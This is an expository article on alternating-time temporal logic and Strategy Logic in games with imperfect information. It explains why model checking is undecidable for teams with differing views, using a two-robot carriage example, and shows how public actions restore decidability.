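# Public actions and hierarchical information: two restrictions that make strategic ability decidable in games with imperfect information

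## Games with hidden information and the logics of strategic ability

Strategic logics are formal languages for stating what the players of a game can bring about, alone or in groups. Computer scientists use them to specify and check systems whose parts act independently, such as communication protocols, auctions or teams of robots. A typical statement is that two components can together keep a system out of a failure state, whatever a third does. When every player sees the whole state of the game, an algorithm can determine whether such a statement is true of a system, given a finite description of it. When players see different things and remember everything they have seen, no algorithm works for every case. Two restrictions make an algorithm possible again: public actions, where every player sees every action, and hierarchical information, where the players can be ranked so that each observes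 at least as much as the next.

The best-known strategic logic is alternating-time temporal logic, which Alur, Henzinger and Kupferman proposed in *Alternating-Time Temporal Logic* as an extension of older temporal logics. The older logics could state that something happens on every run of a system, or on some run, but not that one party can make it happen when different parties control different choices. For example, if several processors share a memory, an older formula could require that processor a always has some possible future in which it reads the memory, but that future might depend on what the other processors do. The new logic can require that a is able to secure access no matter what the others do.

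### Two robots and a carriage

A small game adapted from Jamroga and Penczek's *Specification and Verification of Multi-Agent Systems* illustrates the definitions. Two robots stand on opposite sides of a carriage on a circular track with three positions, 0, 1 and 2. In each round, the robots simultaneously choose whether to push or wait. If they choose the same action, the carriage stays where it is. If only robot 1 pushes, the carriage moves one position forward, and if only robot 2 pushes, it moves one position back. Robot 1 perceives only the colour of the floor, which is the same at positions 0 and 2, and robot 2 perceives only the texture, which is the same at positions 0 and 1.

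| Carriage at | Both push or both wait | Only robot 1 pushes | Only robot 2 pushes | Positions robot 1 cannot rule out at a glance | Positions robot 2 cannot rule out at a glance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | stays at 0 | goes to 1 | goes to 2 | 0, 2 | 0, 1 |
| 1 | stays at 1 | goes to 2 | goes to 0 | 1 | 0, 1 |
| 2 | stays at 2 | goes to 0 | goes to 1 | 0, 2 | 2 |

The general form of such a game is a concurrent game structure, which has a finite set of players, a finite set of states (some of them initial), and a finite set of actions for each player. A joint action J consists of one action for each player, and a transition function δ takes a state s and a joint action J to the next state δ(s, J). A labelling specifies which atomic propositions are true in each state. Here pos0 is true exactly when the carriage is at position 0, and likewise for pos1 and pos2. To model hidden information,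 *Verification of Multi-agent Systems with Imperfect Information and Public Actions* (Belardinelli, Lomuscio and colleagues) adds an indistinguishability relation ∼_a for each player a, an equivalence relation that groups the states player a cannot tell apart. Robot 1 has the groups {0, 2} and {1}, and robot 2 has the groups {0, 1} and {2}. Perfect information is the special case in which every group contains a single state. All three positions are initial states, so a robot may be unsure where the carriage is at the start.

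The carriage game meets neither restriction. When the carriage stays put, neither robot can tell whether both pushed or both waited, so actions are not public. Each robot also notices a difference that the other misses, so their information is not hierarchical.

### What players remember and which strategies they can follow

A history is a finite sequence of states that a play visits, starting from an initial state. Under synchronous perfect recall, a player counts the steps and remembers every observation made so far. Formally, player a cannot distinguish histories h and h′, written h ≡_a h′, if they have the same length and their j-th states are related by ∼_a for every j. Two histories that a player can distinguish at one step therefore remain distinguishable at every later step.

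This definition covers a player's observations of states but not the player's own actions. From position 1, the carriage reaches position 2 only if robot 1 pushes and robot 2 waits, and it reaches position 0 only if robot 1 waits and robot 2 pushes. Robot 1 sees the same colours either way, so it cannot distinguish the histories (1, 2) and (1, 0), although it pushed in the first and waited in the second. Berthon, Maubert and colleagues (2020), in *Strategy Logic with Imperfect Information*, point out that leaving out actions does not affect whether a team has a winning strategy or whether a Nash equilibrium exists, though it does matter for some finer notions of equilibrium. A modeller who wants players to remember their own actions can store the last joint action in the state and let each player see its own part of it. This makes the game larger, with up to four copies of each position in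 the carriage example.

A strategy for a player is a function that assigns an action to every history, but the player cannot always carry it out. Suppose the carriage starts at position 0 and robot 1 wants to keep it away from position 1 for ever, whatever robot 2 does. Robot 1 would succeed by waiting whenever the carriage is at 0 and pushing whenever it is at 2. Waiting at 0 leaves the carriage there or lets robot 2 push it back to 2, and pushing at 2 either holds it there or moves it forward to 0, so it never reaches 1. But robot 1 cannot tell position 0 from position 2, so it does not know when to switch from waiting to pushing.

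The uniformity requirement rules out this strategy. A strategy σ for player a is uniform if σ(h) = σ(h′) whenever h ≡_a h′. The strategy above is not uniform because it chooses "wait" after (0, 0) and "push" after (0, 2), two histories that look the same to robot 1.

No uniform strategy wins either. Robot 1 must wait in the first round, because if it pushes and robot 2 waits, the carriage moves to position 1. After that round the carriage is at 0 or 2, and robot 1 cannot tell which. If robot 1 then pushes, it loses if the carriage is at 0 and robot 2 waits, and if it waits, it loses if the carriage is at 2 and robot 2 pushes. Perfect memory does not help, because robot 1 has observed nothing that distinguishes the two positions.

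A joint strategy for a coalition A gives each member a strategy that is uniform with respect to what that member observes. The members may agree on a plan beforehand, but they do not pool their observations during play.

### ATL*

ATL* is the full version of alternating-time temporal logic. Extended with the knowledge operators explained below, it has two kinds of formula, which Belardinelli and colleagues generate by the following grammar:

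φ ::= p | ¬φ | φ ∧ φ | K_a φ | C_A φ | D_A φ | ⟨⟨A⟩⟩ψ

ψ ::= φ | ¬ψ | ψ ∧ ψ | X ψ | ψ U ψ

A formula φ is true or false after a history, and a formula ψ is true or false at a given point in an infinite play. X ψ means that ψ is true at the next step. ψ₁ U ψ₂ means that ψ₂ becomes true at some point and ψ₁ is true until then. The abbreviation F ψ means that ψ is true now or later, and the abbreviation G ψ means that ψ is true from now on.

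The formula ⟨⟨A⟩⟩ψ, where ⟨⟨A⟩⟩ is the strategic operator, is true after a history h if coalition A has a joint strategy such that ψ is true of every infinite play that extends h and in which the members of A follow that strategy from h onwards. The players outside A may do anything, even act on information they do not have. Restricting them to uniform strategies would not change the truth of the formula, because each opponent can play its part in any one of these plays by counting steps and following a fixed list of actions, which is a uniform strategy.

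In this notation, the failed plan of robot 1 is the formula ⟨⟨1⟩⟩G ¬pos1. It is true at position 0 if robot 1 sees everything and false in the game as it stands. Another example is the formula

⟨⟨1,2⟩⟩(X pos0 ∧ X X ¬pos0),

which means that the two robots can leave the carriage at position 0 for one round and have it somewhere else a round later. It is true at position 0: both wait in the first round, and robot 1 alone pushes in the second. The robots need memory for this, if only to count to two. A pair of strategies that depended on the current position alone would prescribe the same actions at position 0 both times, and the carriage would either leave at once or never.

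The formula also shows the difference between ATL* and its fragment ATL. In ATL each strategic operator governs exactly one temporal operator, as in ⟨⟨A⟩⟩F φ, whereas ATL* allows any combination of temporal operators. Alur and colleagues give the example ⟨⟨a⟩⟩(F G ¬req ∨ G F grant), which ATL cannot express. It means that player a can ensure that requests eventually cease or that grants occur infinitely often.

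When ⟨⟨A⟩⟩ψ is false, the other players may still be unable to prevent ψ. For example, starting from position 0, robot 1 cannot guarantee that the carriage is still there after one round, because robot 2 might choose the opposite action. But robot 2 cannot guarantee that the carriage leaves, because it might choose the same action as robot 1. This happens because the robots choose simultaneously, so it can occur even when no information is hidden.

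### Knowledge operators

K_a φ means that player a knows φ, in the sense that φ is true after every history that a cannot distinguish from the actual one. If the game has just begun with the carriage at 0, K_1 ¬pos1 is true because robot 1 can rule out position 1, but K_1 pos0 is false because robot 1 cannot tell position 0 from position 2.

The other two operators concern groups. Distributed knowledge, D_A φ, means that φ is true after every history that no member of A can tell apart from the actual one. Roughly, the members would know φ if they put their observations together. When the carriage is at position 0, robot 1 can exclude position 1 and robot 2 can exclude position 2, so D_{1,2} pos0 is true even though neither robot alone knows where the carriage is.

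Common knowledge, C_A φ, is much more demanding. It requires that everyone in A knows φ, that everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on. Formally, two states are linked if a chain of states connects them in which each state looks like the next to some member of A. Two histories match if their states are linked one by one, and C_A φ holds after a history if φ holds after every history that matches it. In the carriage game, robot 1 cannot tell position 0 from position 2, and robot 2 cannot tell position 0 from position 1. All three positions are therefore linked, so at the start of play the robots have no common knowledge that rules out any of them.

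When a formula contains both knowledge and strategies, its truth can depend on whether players are assumed to know each other's strategies. Suppose robot 2 follows the strategy of always waiting, and the carriage has gone from 1 to 2. Robot 1 cannot distinguish this history from (1, 0), which can occur only if robot 2 pushes. *Reasoning about Knowledge and Strategies under Hierarchical Information* (Maubert and Murano, 2018) distinguishes two semantics. On the informed semantics, robot 1 knows robot 2's strategy, so it rules out (1, 0) and knows that the carriage is at 2. On the uninformed semantics, K ranges over all indistinguishable histories, including those in which players depart from their strategies, so robot 1 does not know the position.

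The definition of K_a above is the uninformed one. Maubert and Murano report that every extension of ATL and Strategy Logic with knowledge they know of uses this semantics, while earlier work on constructing distributed programs from specifications about knowledge uses the informed one, though not always explicitly. The informed semantics fits teammates who know one another's strategies because they have agreed on a plan, and the uninformed semantics fits distributed systems in which a component receives only its own program, as is often the case. The choice also affects which problems an algorithm can solve, so it helps to check which semantics a given result assumes.

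### Having a strategy and knowing that it works

The definition of ⟨⟨A⟩⟩ψ given above is the objective semantics. It requires that there is a uniform strategy that ensures ψ from the actual history. This is the point of view of a designer who knows the true state of the game and asks whether there are programs for the players that will succeed. The players themselves may not know that these programs will succeed.

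Under the subjective semantics, the strategy must succeed from the actual history and also from every history that some member of A cannot distinguish from it. At position 0, the formula ⟨⟨1,2⟩⟩G ¬pos1 is true under the objective semantics, since the robots can both wait forever. It is false under the subjective semantics, because robot 2 cannot exclude that the carriage is already at position 1, in which case every strategy fails. Belardinelli and colleagues observe that knowledge needs no operator of its own under the subjective semantics, since K_a φ is equivalent to ⟨⟨a⟩⟩(φ U φ), which is true exactly when φ is true now after every history that a considers possible.

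Jamroga and Penczek distinguish four increasingly strong senses in which a player can achieve a goal, and these senses differ in the carriage game. The weakest requires only that some strategy achieves the goal, whether or not the player could carry it out. Robot 1 can keep the carriage away from position 1 forever only in this weakest sense.

For the other three, take the more modest goal X ¬pos1, that the carriage is not at position 1 after the next round, and let the carriage start at position 0. Robot 2 can achieve this by pushing, so it has the ability in the objective sense. But robot 2 does not know that it does, because for all it knows the carriage is at position 1, where robot 1 can hold the carriage in place by copying robot 2. Robot 1 succeeds by waiting at position 0 and by pushing at position 2, so it knows that it has a winning strategy whichever of the two is the actual position.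 Philosophers would say that it has a strategy de dicto but not de re. There is no particular strategy that it knows to work, because neither pushing nor waiting is safe in both positions.

For a single player, the subjective semantics captures ability de re. For coalitions, ability de re has several versions. It can require that every member knows the strategy is winning, that this is common knowledge, or only that the members could work it out by combining what they know. The subjective semantics of Belardinelli and colleagues corresponds to the first version.

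### Strategy Logic

ATL* has no names for strategies. Each ⟨⟨A⟩⟩ introduces new strategies for the members of A and discards all earlier ones, so a formula cannot hold one player's strategy fixed while varying another's, as most solution concepts in game theory require. Strategy Logic (SL) makes this possible by treating strategies as objects. *Reasoning About Strategies* (Mogavero, Murano and colleagues, 2011) developed a version of SL for games with perfect information, which adds three constructions to the Boolean and temporal ones. Theформula ⟨⟨x⟩⟩φ means that φ is true for some strategy x, xφ means that φ is true for all strategies x, and the binding (a, x)φ means that φ is true when player a uses strategy x. Once every player has a strategy, exactly one infinite play results, and the temporal operators refer to that play.

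With three players, the ATL* formula ⟨⟨1,2⟩⟩G ¬fail becomes

⟨⟨x⟩⟩⟨⟨y⟩⟩z(1, x)(2, y)(3, z) G ¬fail.

Because quantification and binding are separate, one can also write formulas that have no counterpart in ATL*, for instance by binding players 1 and 2 to the same strategy x.

The standard example of something that needs the extra power is a Nash equilibrium, a choice of strategies such that no player can do better by changing its own strategy while the others keep theirs. Suppose robot 1 has the goal ψ₁ and robot 2 the goal ψ₂, and each cares only about whether its own goal is met. The existence of an equilibrium is then the formula

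⟨⟨x₁⟩⟩⟨⟨x₂⟩⟩(1, x₁)(2, x₂)[((⟨⟨y⟩⟩(1, y)ψ₁) → ψ₁) ∧ ((⟨⟨y⟩⟩(2, y)ψ₂) → ψ₂)].

The first part inside the square brackets means that if robot 1 could reach its goal by switching to some strategy y, then it already reaches that goal with x₁. The binding (1, y) replaces only robot 1's strategy, so robot 2 stays with x₂. The second part is the same condition for robot 2. Mogavero and colleagues state that ATL* cannot express this property.

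Whether the formula is true depends on the goals. Suppose robot 1's goal is for the carriage to be at position 0 after one round, and robot 2's goal is for it to be elsewhere. Then for any pair of strategies, exactly one robot misses its goal, and it could have reached that goal by choosing the other action, so there is no equilibrium. Mogavero and colleagues find the same for paper, rock, scissors. These formulas quantify only over deterministic strategies, so they don't cover the familiar equilibrium in which each player chooses at random.

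In SL, unlike in ATL*, a quantifier introduces a strategy without tying it to a player, so when information is hidden it is unclear whose observations the strategy should be uniform for. Berthon and colleagues solve this by attaching an observation o to the quantifier, so that ⟨⟨x⟩⟩^o φ means that φ is true for some strategy x that is uniform with respect to o. A player may then change what it can observe during a game by changing its strategy. One can instead require a strategy to be uniform for every player who will use it, or drop the separate step of binding strategies to players and quantify directly over a named player's strategies.

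Berthon and colleagues also add an outcome quantifier, A. The formula A ψ means that ψ is true of all plays consistent with the strategies now in use, so some players may be left without a strategy. The distributed synthesis problem asks for strategies with which several components with different views jointly guarantee ψ. Berthon and colleagues write it as ⟨⟨x₁⟩⟩^o₁ … ⟨⟨xₙ⟩⟩^oₙ (a₁, x₁) … (aₙ, xₙ) A ψ.

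### Model checking and what it costs

The model-checking problem takes a finite game structure and a formula as input and asks whether the formula is true at every initial state. Complexity classes describe how hard this problem is. A problem is in PTIME if some algorithm solves it in a number of steps that grows at most polynomially with the input size n. It is in EXPTIME if the bound is 2 raised to a polynomial in n, in 2EXPTIME if the bound is a double exponential, and in k-EXPTIME if the bound is a tower of k exponentials. For n = 5, the single exponential 2^n is 32, the double exponential is about 4.3 billion, and the triple exponential has more than a billion digits. A problem is complete for a class if it belongs to the class and is at least as hard as every other problem in it. A decidable problem is non-elementary if it is not in k-EXPTIME for any fixed k, and a problem is undecidable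 if no algorithm answers correctly on every input. ATL* model checking with hidden information and perfect recall is undecidable, even for three players and the single formula ⟨⟨1,2⟩⟩G p.

Model checking is much easier with perfect information. Alur and colleagues show that for ATL it is then PTIME-complete and takes time proportional to the number of transitions times the length of the formula. Their algorithm works backwards. To evaluate ⟨⟨1⟩⟩G ¬pos1 in the carriage game, it starts with the positions where ¬pos1 is true, 0 and 2, and removes any from which robot 1 cannot force the next position to lie in the remaining set. Robot 1 can wait at 0 and push at 2, so the algorithm removes neither position and reports both as winning. But robot 1 cannot carry out this strategy. The algorithm chooses an action for each position separately, whereas with hidden information a player must choose the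 same action at all positions that look the same to it.

Automata theory is the main tool for ATL* and for most of the decidability results under hidden information. A finite automaton on words has finitely many states, processes a sequence one symbol at a time and accepts or rejects according to the state in which it ends. It can therefore describe a set of histories finitely. Automata on infinite words do the same for infinite plays. A common type, the parity automaton, assigns a number to each state and accepts if the smallest number that occurs infinitely often is even. Every temporal formula without strategic or knowledge operators has an equivalent parity automaton, with up to doubly exponentially many states in the length of the formula. Tree automata process all branches of an infinite tree at once. They can be applied to strategies because a strategy is a tree with a node for each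 history and an action at each node. If a tree automaton accepts exactly the winning strategies, then a winning strategy exists if and only if the automaton accepts at least one tree, which algorithms can test.

Alur and colleagues use this method to show that ATL* model checking with perfect information is 2EXPTIME-complete. They evaluate a formula from the inside out, so each step handles a formula ⟨⟨A⟩⟩ψ in which ψ contains no strategic operators. One tree automaton accepts the trees in which every branch satisfies ψ, and a second, no larger than the game, accepts the trees that arise from strategies of A. The coalition can enforce ψ if both automata accept the same tree. The test takes time |S|^(2^O(|ψ|)), where |S| is the size of the game and |ψ| the length of the formula. The double exponential comes from the formula, and for formulas of bounded length the problem is in PTIME. In practice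 formulas tend to be short and games large, so the double exponential is less of an obstacle than it looks, although the number of states may be exponential in the size of the description an engineer starts from.

Strategy Logic is harder to model-check, even when nothing is hidden. Mogavero and colleagues prove that the problem is non-elementary in the length of the formula, though still polynomial in the size of the game. The complexity rises with the number of alternations between "there is a strategy" and "for all strategies". Model checking is in 2EXPTIME for a fragment that still contains ATL* but allows only a single temporal goal at a time.

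Hidden information also makes games harder to solve. Berthon and colleagues cite a result of John Reif on games in which one player tries to reach a target state against one opponent. Deciding whether that player can win is in PTIME with perfect information and EXPTIME-complete without it. With two cooperating players who see different things, the automata method also becomes difficult to apply. A tree automaton handles different branches independently, but uniformity requires a player to choose the same action after any two histories the player cannot tell apart, even when they lie on different branches that may have separated arbitrarily long ago.

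## Why verification is undecidable when players see different things

Verification is decidable when one player with a partial view plays against everyone else, because an algorithm can convert the game into a larger game with perfect information and solve that instead. The conversion fails when two players have to cooperate and each observes something that the other misses. No other method works for all such games, because these games can simulate any computer program.

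### One player against an adversary

Berwanger, Kaiser and Puchala (2011), in *A Perfect-Information Construction for Coordination in Games*, trace the conversion to the computer scientist John Reif. It keeps track of the set K of all states the game might be in, given what the player has done and observed so far. If player a chooses action α and then observes the group o of indistinguishable states, the new set is

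K′ = {δ(s, J) : s ∈ K and α is a's action in J} ∩ o.

These sets are the positions of the new game. In each round, player a chooses α, the adversary chooses an observation o for which K′ is not empty, and both see the resulting set.

Take the carriage game from the point of view of robot 1, and suppose it knows that the carriage starts at position 0. Only four sets can arise:

| Positions robot 1 considers possible | After robot 1 pushes | After robot 1 waits |
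|---|---|---|
| {0} | {0} or {1} | {0, 2} |
| {1} | {1} or {2} | {0} or {1} |
| {2} | {0, 2} | {1} or {2} |
| {0, 2} | {0, 2} or {1} | {0, 2} or {1} |

To keep the carriage away from position 1 forever, robot 1 has to avoid the set {1}. The backwards algorithm for perfect information starts with the other three sets and removes {0, 2}, because pushing and waiting may both lead to {1}. It then removes {0}, because pushing may lead to {1} and waiting leads to {0, 2}. It also removes {2}, because pushing leads to {0, 2} and waiting may lead to {1}. No sets are left, so the algorithm now gives the correct result that robot 1 has no winning strategy.

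The method works because robot 1 can compute the current set from its own actions and observations, so any strategy that depends on the sets is uniform in the original game. Reif used the construction for games where the goal is to reach a target. Berwanger and colleagues note that it extends to every goal that an automaton on infinite words can describe, provided the player can observe whatever the goal depends on.

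The new game can be exponentially larger than the original. A game with n states can give rise to 2^n − 1 non-empty sets, so an algorithm that takes polynomial time in the size of the new game can take exponential time in n. In the worst case this is unavoidable, because reaching a target with a partial view is EXPTIME-complete. *The complexity of two-player games of incomplete information* (Reif, 1984) gives the complexity as doubly exponential. The two results agree because Reif measures the input by the length of the string that describes a position, and strings of length m can describe exponentially many positions in m.

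### Two teammates with different views

A single player who tracks a single set cannot represent two cooperating players, because that player would choose both actions using both players' observations, while teammate 1 cannot act on something that only teammate 2 has seen. Tracking a separate set for each teammate also fails, because what teammate 1 should expect to happen next depends on what teammate 2 does, which depends on observations teammate 1 has not made.

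Berwanger and colleagues illustrate the problem with a game in which nature gives each of two teammates a private bit in every round, and each replies with a bit. Suppose the replies must be equal unless both private bits are 1, in which case they must differ. If the private bits are (0, 0), teammate 1's reply to 0 must equal teammate 2's reply to 0. If they are (0, 1), teammate 1's reply to 0 must also equal teammate 2's reply to 1. If they are (1, 0), teammate 1's reply to 1 must equal teammate 2's reply to 0. All four replies are then the same, so the team fails when both private bits are 1. A teammate who sees a 0 knows the private bits are not both 1, but its reply still matters for that case because its partner may be unable to rule it out.

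Teammate 1 must act the same way after any two histories it cannot tell apart. Teammate 2 may confuse the second history with a third, teammate 1 may confuse the third with a fourth, and so on. To choose well, each teammate has to consider what the other considers possible, what the other thinks it considers possible, and so on, in a chain that can grow with every round. Berwanger and colleagues give a perfect-information version of such games, in which each position records the whole network of histories and the links between them, but this version is infinite. They also cite an example by Arnold and Walukiewicz in which winning strategies depend on how many rounds have passed, so any perfect-information version needs infinitely many states. No construction can turn every such game into a finite game with perfect information, because algorithms can solve those finite games and the original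 problem is undecidable.

### Reciting a computation

The undecidability proof uses Turing machines, the standard mathematical model of a computer. A Turing machine has finitely many control states, an unlimited tape divided into cells, and a head that stands on one cell at a time. In each step it reads the symbol under the head, writes a new one, moves the head one cell left or right and enters a new control state. It halts if it has no rule for the current state and symbol. A configuration is a complete snapshot of the machine and can be written as a word. For example, a₁ q a₂ a₃ means that the tape holds a₁ a₂ a₃, the control state is q and the head is on the second cell. No algorithm can decide for every machine whether it halts when started on an empty tape. If one can build, for each machine M, a game that the team wins exactly when M halts, no algorithm can solve all such games.

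Lecture notes by Demaine and Heroor (2014), in *Algorithmic Lower Bounds*, describe a game of this kind. Two teammates must recite M's computation, one configuration after another, up to a halting configuration. A referee, which is part of the rules of the game, checks them. It has finitely many states, so it cannot store configurations of arbitrary length.

Each teammate keeps two bookmarks, A and B, in the text of the computation. In every round the adversary privately asks each teammate for A or for B. The teammate states the next symbol at that bookmark and moves the bookmark forward. Suppose both A bookmarks stand at the beginning of configuration i. The adversary can now choose between two checks:

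- It asks both teammates for A. They should recite the same symbols, and the referee compares these one by one.
- It asks teammate 1 for A and teammate 2 for B until teammate 1 has finished the configuration, and only then asks both for A. Teammate 1 now recites configuration i + 1 while teammate 2 recites configuration i. Since a step of M changes a configuration only near the head, the referee can check the step by remembering the last few symbols.

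Neither teammate can tell which check is under way. In the second check, teammate 1 receives only requests for A, just as it would in the first. Teammate 2 receives a run of requests for B and then requests for A. It would receive the same requests if the adversary had also asked teammate 1 for B during that run, but then the A bookmarks would still be level and the referee would be testing for equality.

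This secrecy forces both teammates to recite M's computation correctly. The referee knows the initial configuration, so the teammates have to recite that correctly. If teammate 2 has to recite configuration i correctly, then teammate 1 has to recite the correct configuration i + 1, in case the referee is checking the step. Teammate 2 then has to recite the same configuration i + 1, in case the referee is checking for equality. If M halts, the teammates can recite the true computation and win. If M runs forever, any recital that ends in a halting configuration contains a false step, which the referee can detect with some sequence of requests.

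A game with finitely many positions can simulate a machine with an unlimited tape because the players' strategies encode the tape's contents. Demaine and Hearn explain in *Constraint Logic* that a position must eventually repeat, but the players do not know when it has. To play well, they have to remember the entire history, and the description of the game does not include their memory.

### The undecidability theorems

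Peterson and Reif (1979), in *Multiple-person alternation*, introduced machines that model team games with incomplete information. Reif and Peterson (1981), in *Decision Algorithms for Multiplayer Games of Incomplete Information*, cite that paper for a three-player game that uses constant memory and has an undecidable outcome. They add that whenever the team members cannot be ranked by what they see, some game with the same players and viewing rights is undecidable. Demaine and Hearn later found several problems in the 1979 proof and showed that one of the paper's games, TEAM-PEEK, is decidable. But they confirmed the main claim with an improved version of another game from the paper. Peterson, Reif and Azhar (2001), in *Lower bounds for multiplayer noncooperative games of incomplete information*, also state that multiplayer games are undecidable in general.

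This early work had no connection with program design. *Synthesis of Winning Strategies for Interaction under Partial Information* (Puchala, 2013) recounts that Amir Pnueli and Roni Rosner brought the two together in 1990. They objected that existing synthesis methods always produced a single program that receives every input, which is of little use for problems like mutual exclusion that require several processes. They then proved that distributed synthesis is undecidable in general. The private-bits game has essentially the structure they used, in which each component receives its own input from the environment and the specification forces the components to produce the run of a Turing machine. Whether synthesis is decidable for a given system depends on which components can communicate.

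The undecidable games can be very simple. Coulombe and Lynch (2018), in *Cooperating in Video Games?*, reduce the problem to a finite automaton that receives four bits per round. The adversary supplies two of them and shows one to each teammate, and each teammate replies with one bit. The team wins if the automaton enters one of a given set of states. No algorithm can decide for every automaton whether the team can force a win. They use this result to show that it is also undecidable whether a team can force a win in *Team Fortress 2*, *Mario Kart* and other video games on custom-designed maps.

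### A tape spread across histories

For ATL, undecidability was for a long time a claim without a published proof. Alur and colleagues had announced it on the strength of a personal communication from Mihalis Yannakakis in 1997. Dima and Ţiplea (2011), in *Model-checking ATL under Imperfect Information and Perfect Recall Semantics is Undecidable*, supplied a proof in which nobody recites anything. For each machine M they construct a game with three players in which the formula

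⟨⟨1,2⟩⟩G ok

is true at the initial state exactly when M does not halt. The proposition ok is true everywhere except in an error state.

The construction represents a configuration by histories of the same length, one for each tape cell and one for each separator between cells. Player 3, who sees everything, chooses which history the play follows. The play alternates between a state where p₁ is true and a state where p₂ is true until player 3 makes it leave. The history represents a cell if the play leaves from a p₁ state and a separator if it leaves from a p₂ state. Player 1 observes only p₁, and player 2 observes only p₂.

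The history for cell i has therefore passed through i states with p₁ and i − 1 with p₂, and the history for the separator to its right has passed through i of each. Player 1 cannot distinguish these two histories. Player 2 cannot distinguish the separator from cell i + 1, because both have passed through i states with p₂. All cells and separators thus form one chain, which gets longer with each round.

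Suppose M is in state q on the second cell, and its rule is to write a₂′, move right and enter state q′. The game simulates this step in two rounds:

| | Cell 1 | Separator | Cell 2 | Separator | Cell 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the step | a₁ | empty | a₂, head in state q | empty | a₃ |
| After one round | a₁ | empty | a₂′ | "from q to q′, right" | a₃ |
| After two rounds | a₁ | empty | a₂′ | empty | a₃, head in state q′ |

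In the history for cell 2, player 1 can avoid the error state only by announcing the move "from q to q′, right". Player 1 cannot tell this history from the one for the separator to the right, so by uniformity it announces the same move there, and the separator records it. In the next round, player 2 must announce the recorded move at the separator to avoid the error state. By uniformity, it also announces this move at cell 3, which puts the head there. Everywhere else, both players must stay idle. For a move to the left, the players exchange roles.

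If M runs forever, players 1 and 2 can avoid the error state: each simulates M and uses the round number and their own count to work out which action to take. If M halts, they have no safe action at the head's cell, so the play reaches the error state. Only the game depends on M, and the formula is in ATL, so the problem is undecidable even for the ATL fragment.

Later papers sometimes misquote the formula. Berthon and colleagues, for example, give it as ⟨⟨a,b⟩⟩F p when they cite Dima and Ţiplea. That formula is also undecidable, as the reciting game shows, but an algorithm can still confirm it when it is true. If a team can force p to become true, it can do so within some fixed number of rounds, so a search through longer and longer strategies will eventually find a winning one, though the search may never end if the team cannot force p. For ⟨⟨1,2⟩⟩G ok, by contrast, a search can establish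 that the formula is false but may run for ever when it is true.

### Changing what players remember or share

Changing which strategies are allowed can make the problem decidable without restricting what the game reveals. The simplest change is to allow only memoryless strategies, which choose an action from the current observation alone. In the carriage game, each robot has two possible observations and two actions, so it has four memoryless strategies. The pair therefore has sixteen joint strategies, and an algorithm can try them all. With memoryless strategies, model checking is Δ₂ᴾ-complete for ATL and PSPACE-complete for ATL*. Δ₂ᴾ is the class of problems an algorithm can solve in polynomial time if it can get the answer to any NP question in a single step, such as whether some memoryless strategy achieves a given goal. PSPACE is the class of problems an algorithm can solve with a polynomial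 amount of memory.

With perfect information, taking away players' memory makes no difference to ATL, as Jamroga, Konikowska and colleagues (2023) point out in *Multi-Valued Verification of Strategic Ability*, although it does to ATL*. With hidden information, it can make true ATL formulas false. For example, a player who sees a code once and must enter it after it disappears needs to remember it.

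Any fixed limit on memory also makes the problem decidable. Reif and Peterson give an algorithm for strategies that depend on only the last m positions, and Berthon, Maubert and Murano note in *Decidability results for ATL with imperfect information and perfect recall* (2018) that bounded memory reduces to the memoryless case. A polynomial limit on the number of moves makes the problem decidable too. Demaine and Heroor place team games with this limit in NEXPTIME, the class of problems whose proposed solutions can be checked in exponential time.

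The problem remains undecidable if strategies must use finite memory but the amount is not fixed. In the reciting game, if M halts, the true computation is finite, and the teammates can win with enough memory to recite it. If M does not halt, they cannot win with any amount of memory. A finite-memory winning strategy therefore exists exactly when M halts, which no algorithm can decide. Requiring strategies to be easy to compute does not help either, because those in Dima and Ţiplea's proof are primitive recursive, meaning a program can compute them using only loops whose number of repetitions is fixed before the loop starts.

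Giving all members of a coalition the same information also avoids the problem. Reif and Peterson observe that replacing teammates who see exactly the same things with a single player does not affect who wins, so the construction with sets of possible states applies again. If the members see different things, one can let them pool their observations in every round and choose their actions based on their distributed knowledge.

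Pooling changes the meaning of the strategic operator and the truth value of some formulas. For example, ⟨⟨1,2⟩⟩G ¬pos1 is false at position 0 under the subjective semantics but true if the robots pool what they see, because together they know that waiting forever keeps pos1 false. A system can use such strategies only if its components can tell each other everything relevant before they act. With less communication the problem can remain undecidable, as *Games meet Concurrency* shows for team games in which teammates exchange messages at a limited rate.

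## Public actions and how they bound what players do not know

In the undecidable games described so far, the adversary keeps making moves that the teammates cannot fully see. In the reciting game, for instance, it sends each teammate a private request in every round. Requiring all actions to be public rules out such moves. Players may still start with different information and see different things during play, but everyone sees every action.

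In 2017, Belardinelli and colleagues turned this idea into a condition on game structures. A structure has only public actions if the following is true for every player a, all states s and s′, and all joint actions J and J′:

if s ∼_a s′ and J ≠ J′, then δ(s, J) ≁_a δ(s′, J′).

Suppose player a cannot tell two states apart. If the players choose different joint actions in them, player a can tell the resulting states apart.

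The condition also applies when s and s′ are the same state, so different joint actions in one state must lead to states that every player can tell apart. The carriage game violates this. Different colours or textures on the floor would not help, because the game has four joint actions, so each robot would need to distinguish at least four states, and there are only three positions.

The usual way to meet the condition is to store the last joint action in the state. Each new state is a pair (t, J), where t is a state of the original game and J is the joint action that led to it. At the start, J is a placeholder ε. Players can confuse two pairs only if their second components are equal. The carriage game then has 3 × (4 + 1) = 15 states. The number of states grows polynomially when the number of players is fixed, but the number of joint actions is exponential in the number of players. Ten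 players with two actions each have 1,024 joint actions, so the new game has 1,025 copies of each original state.

Storing the action this way gives the robots information they did not have before, so it is appropriate only if the players of the real system see one another's moves.

### Only the starting state can remain unknown

The condition implies that if a player cannot distinguish two histories, the players chose the same joint actions in both. All the decidability results for public actions depend on this fact, whose proof takes three steps.

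1. A starting state s and a sequence u of joint actions determine a history, because δ gives exactly one next state each time.
2. Suppose player a cannot distinguish the history that starts at s and follows u from the one that starts at s′ and follows u′. Then the histories have the same length, and at every step their states look the same to a.
3. If u and u′ differed at some step, the two states before that step would look the same to a, and the joint actions would be different. By the condition, a could tell the next two states apart, which contradicts step 2. So u = u′.

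After any history, player a therefore considers at most one history possible for each initial state. The player can be unsure only about the initial state. If a knew it, a could compute the current state from the actions it has seen.

A player's uncertainty about the initial state can only shrink. At the beginning, player a cannot rule out the initial states that look the same to a as the actual one. Player a rules out an initial state t as soon as the play looks different from how it would have looked from t, and because a has perfect recall, t stays ruled out. In a game with N initial states, a player starts with at most N candidates and can eliminate candidates at most N − 1 times.

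The same bound applies to what players think about each other. In the undecidable games, the chain of histories linking what teammates consider possible can grow with every round. When actions are public, all histories in such a chain share the same sequence of joint actions, so the chain contains at most N different histories, however long the game lasts.

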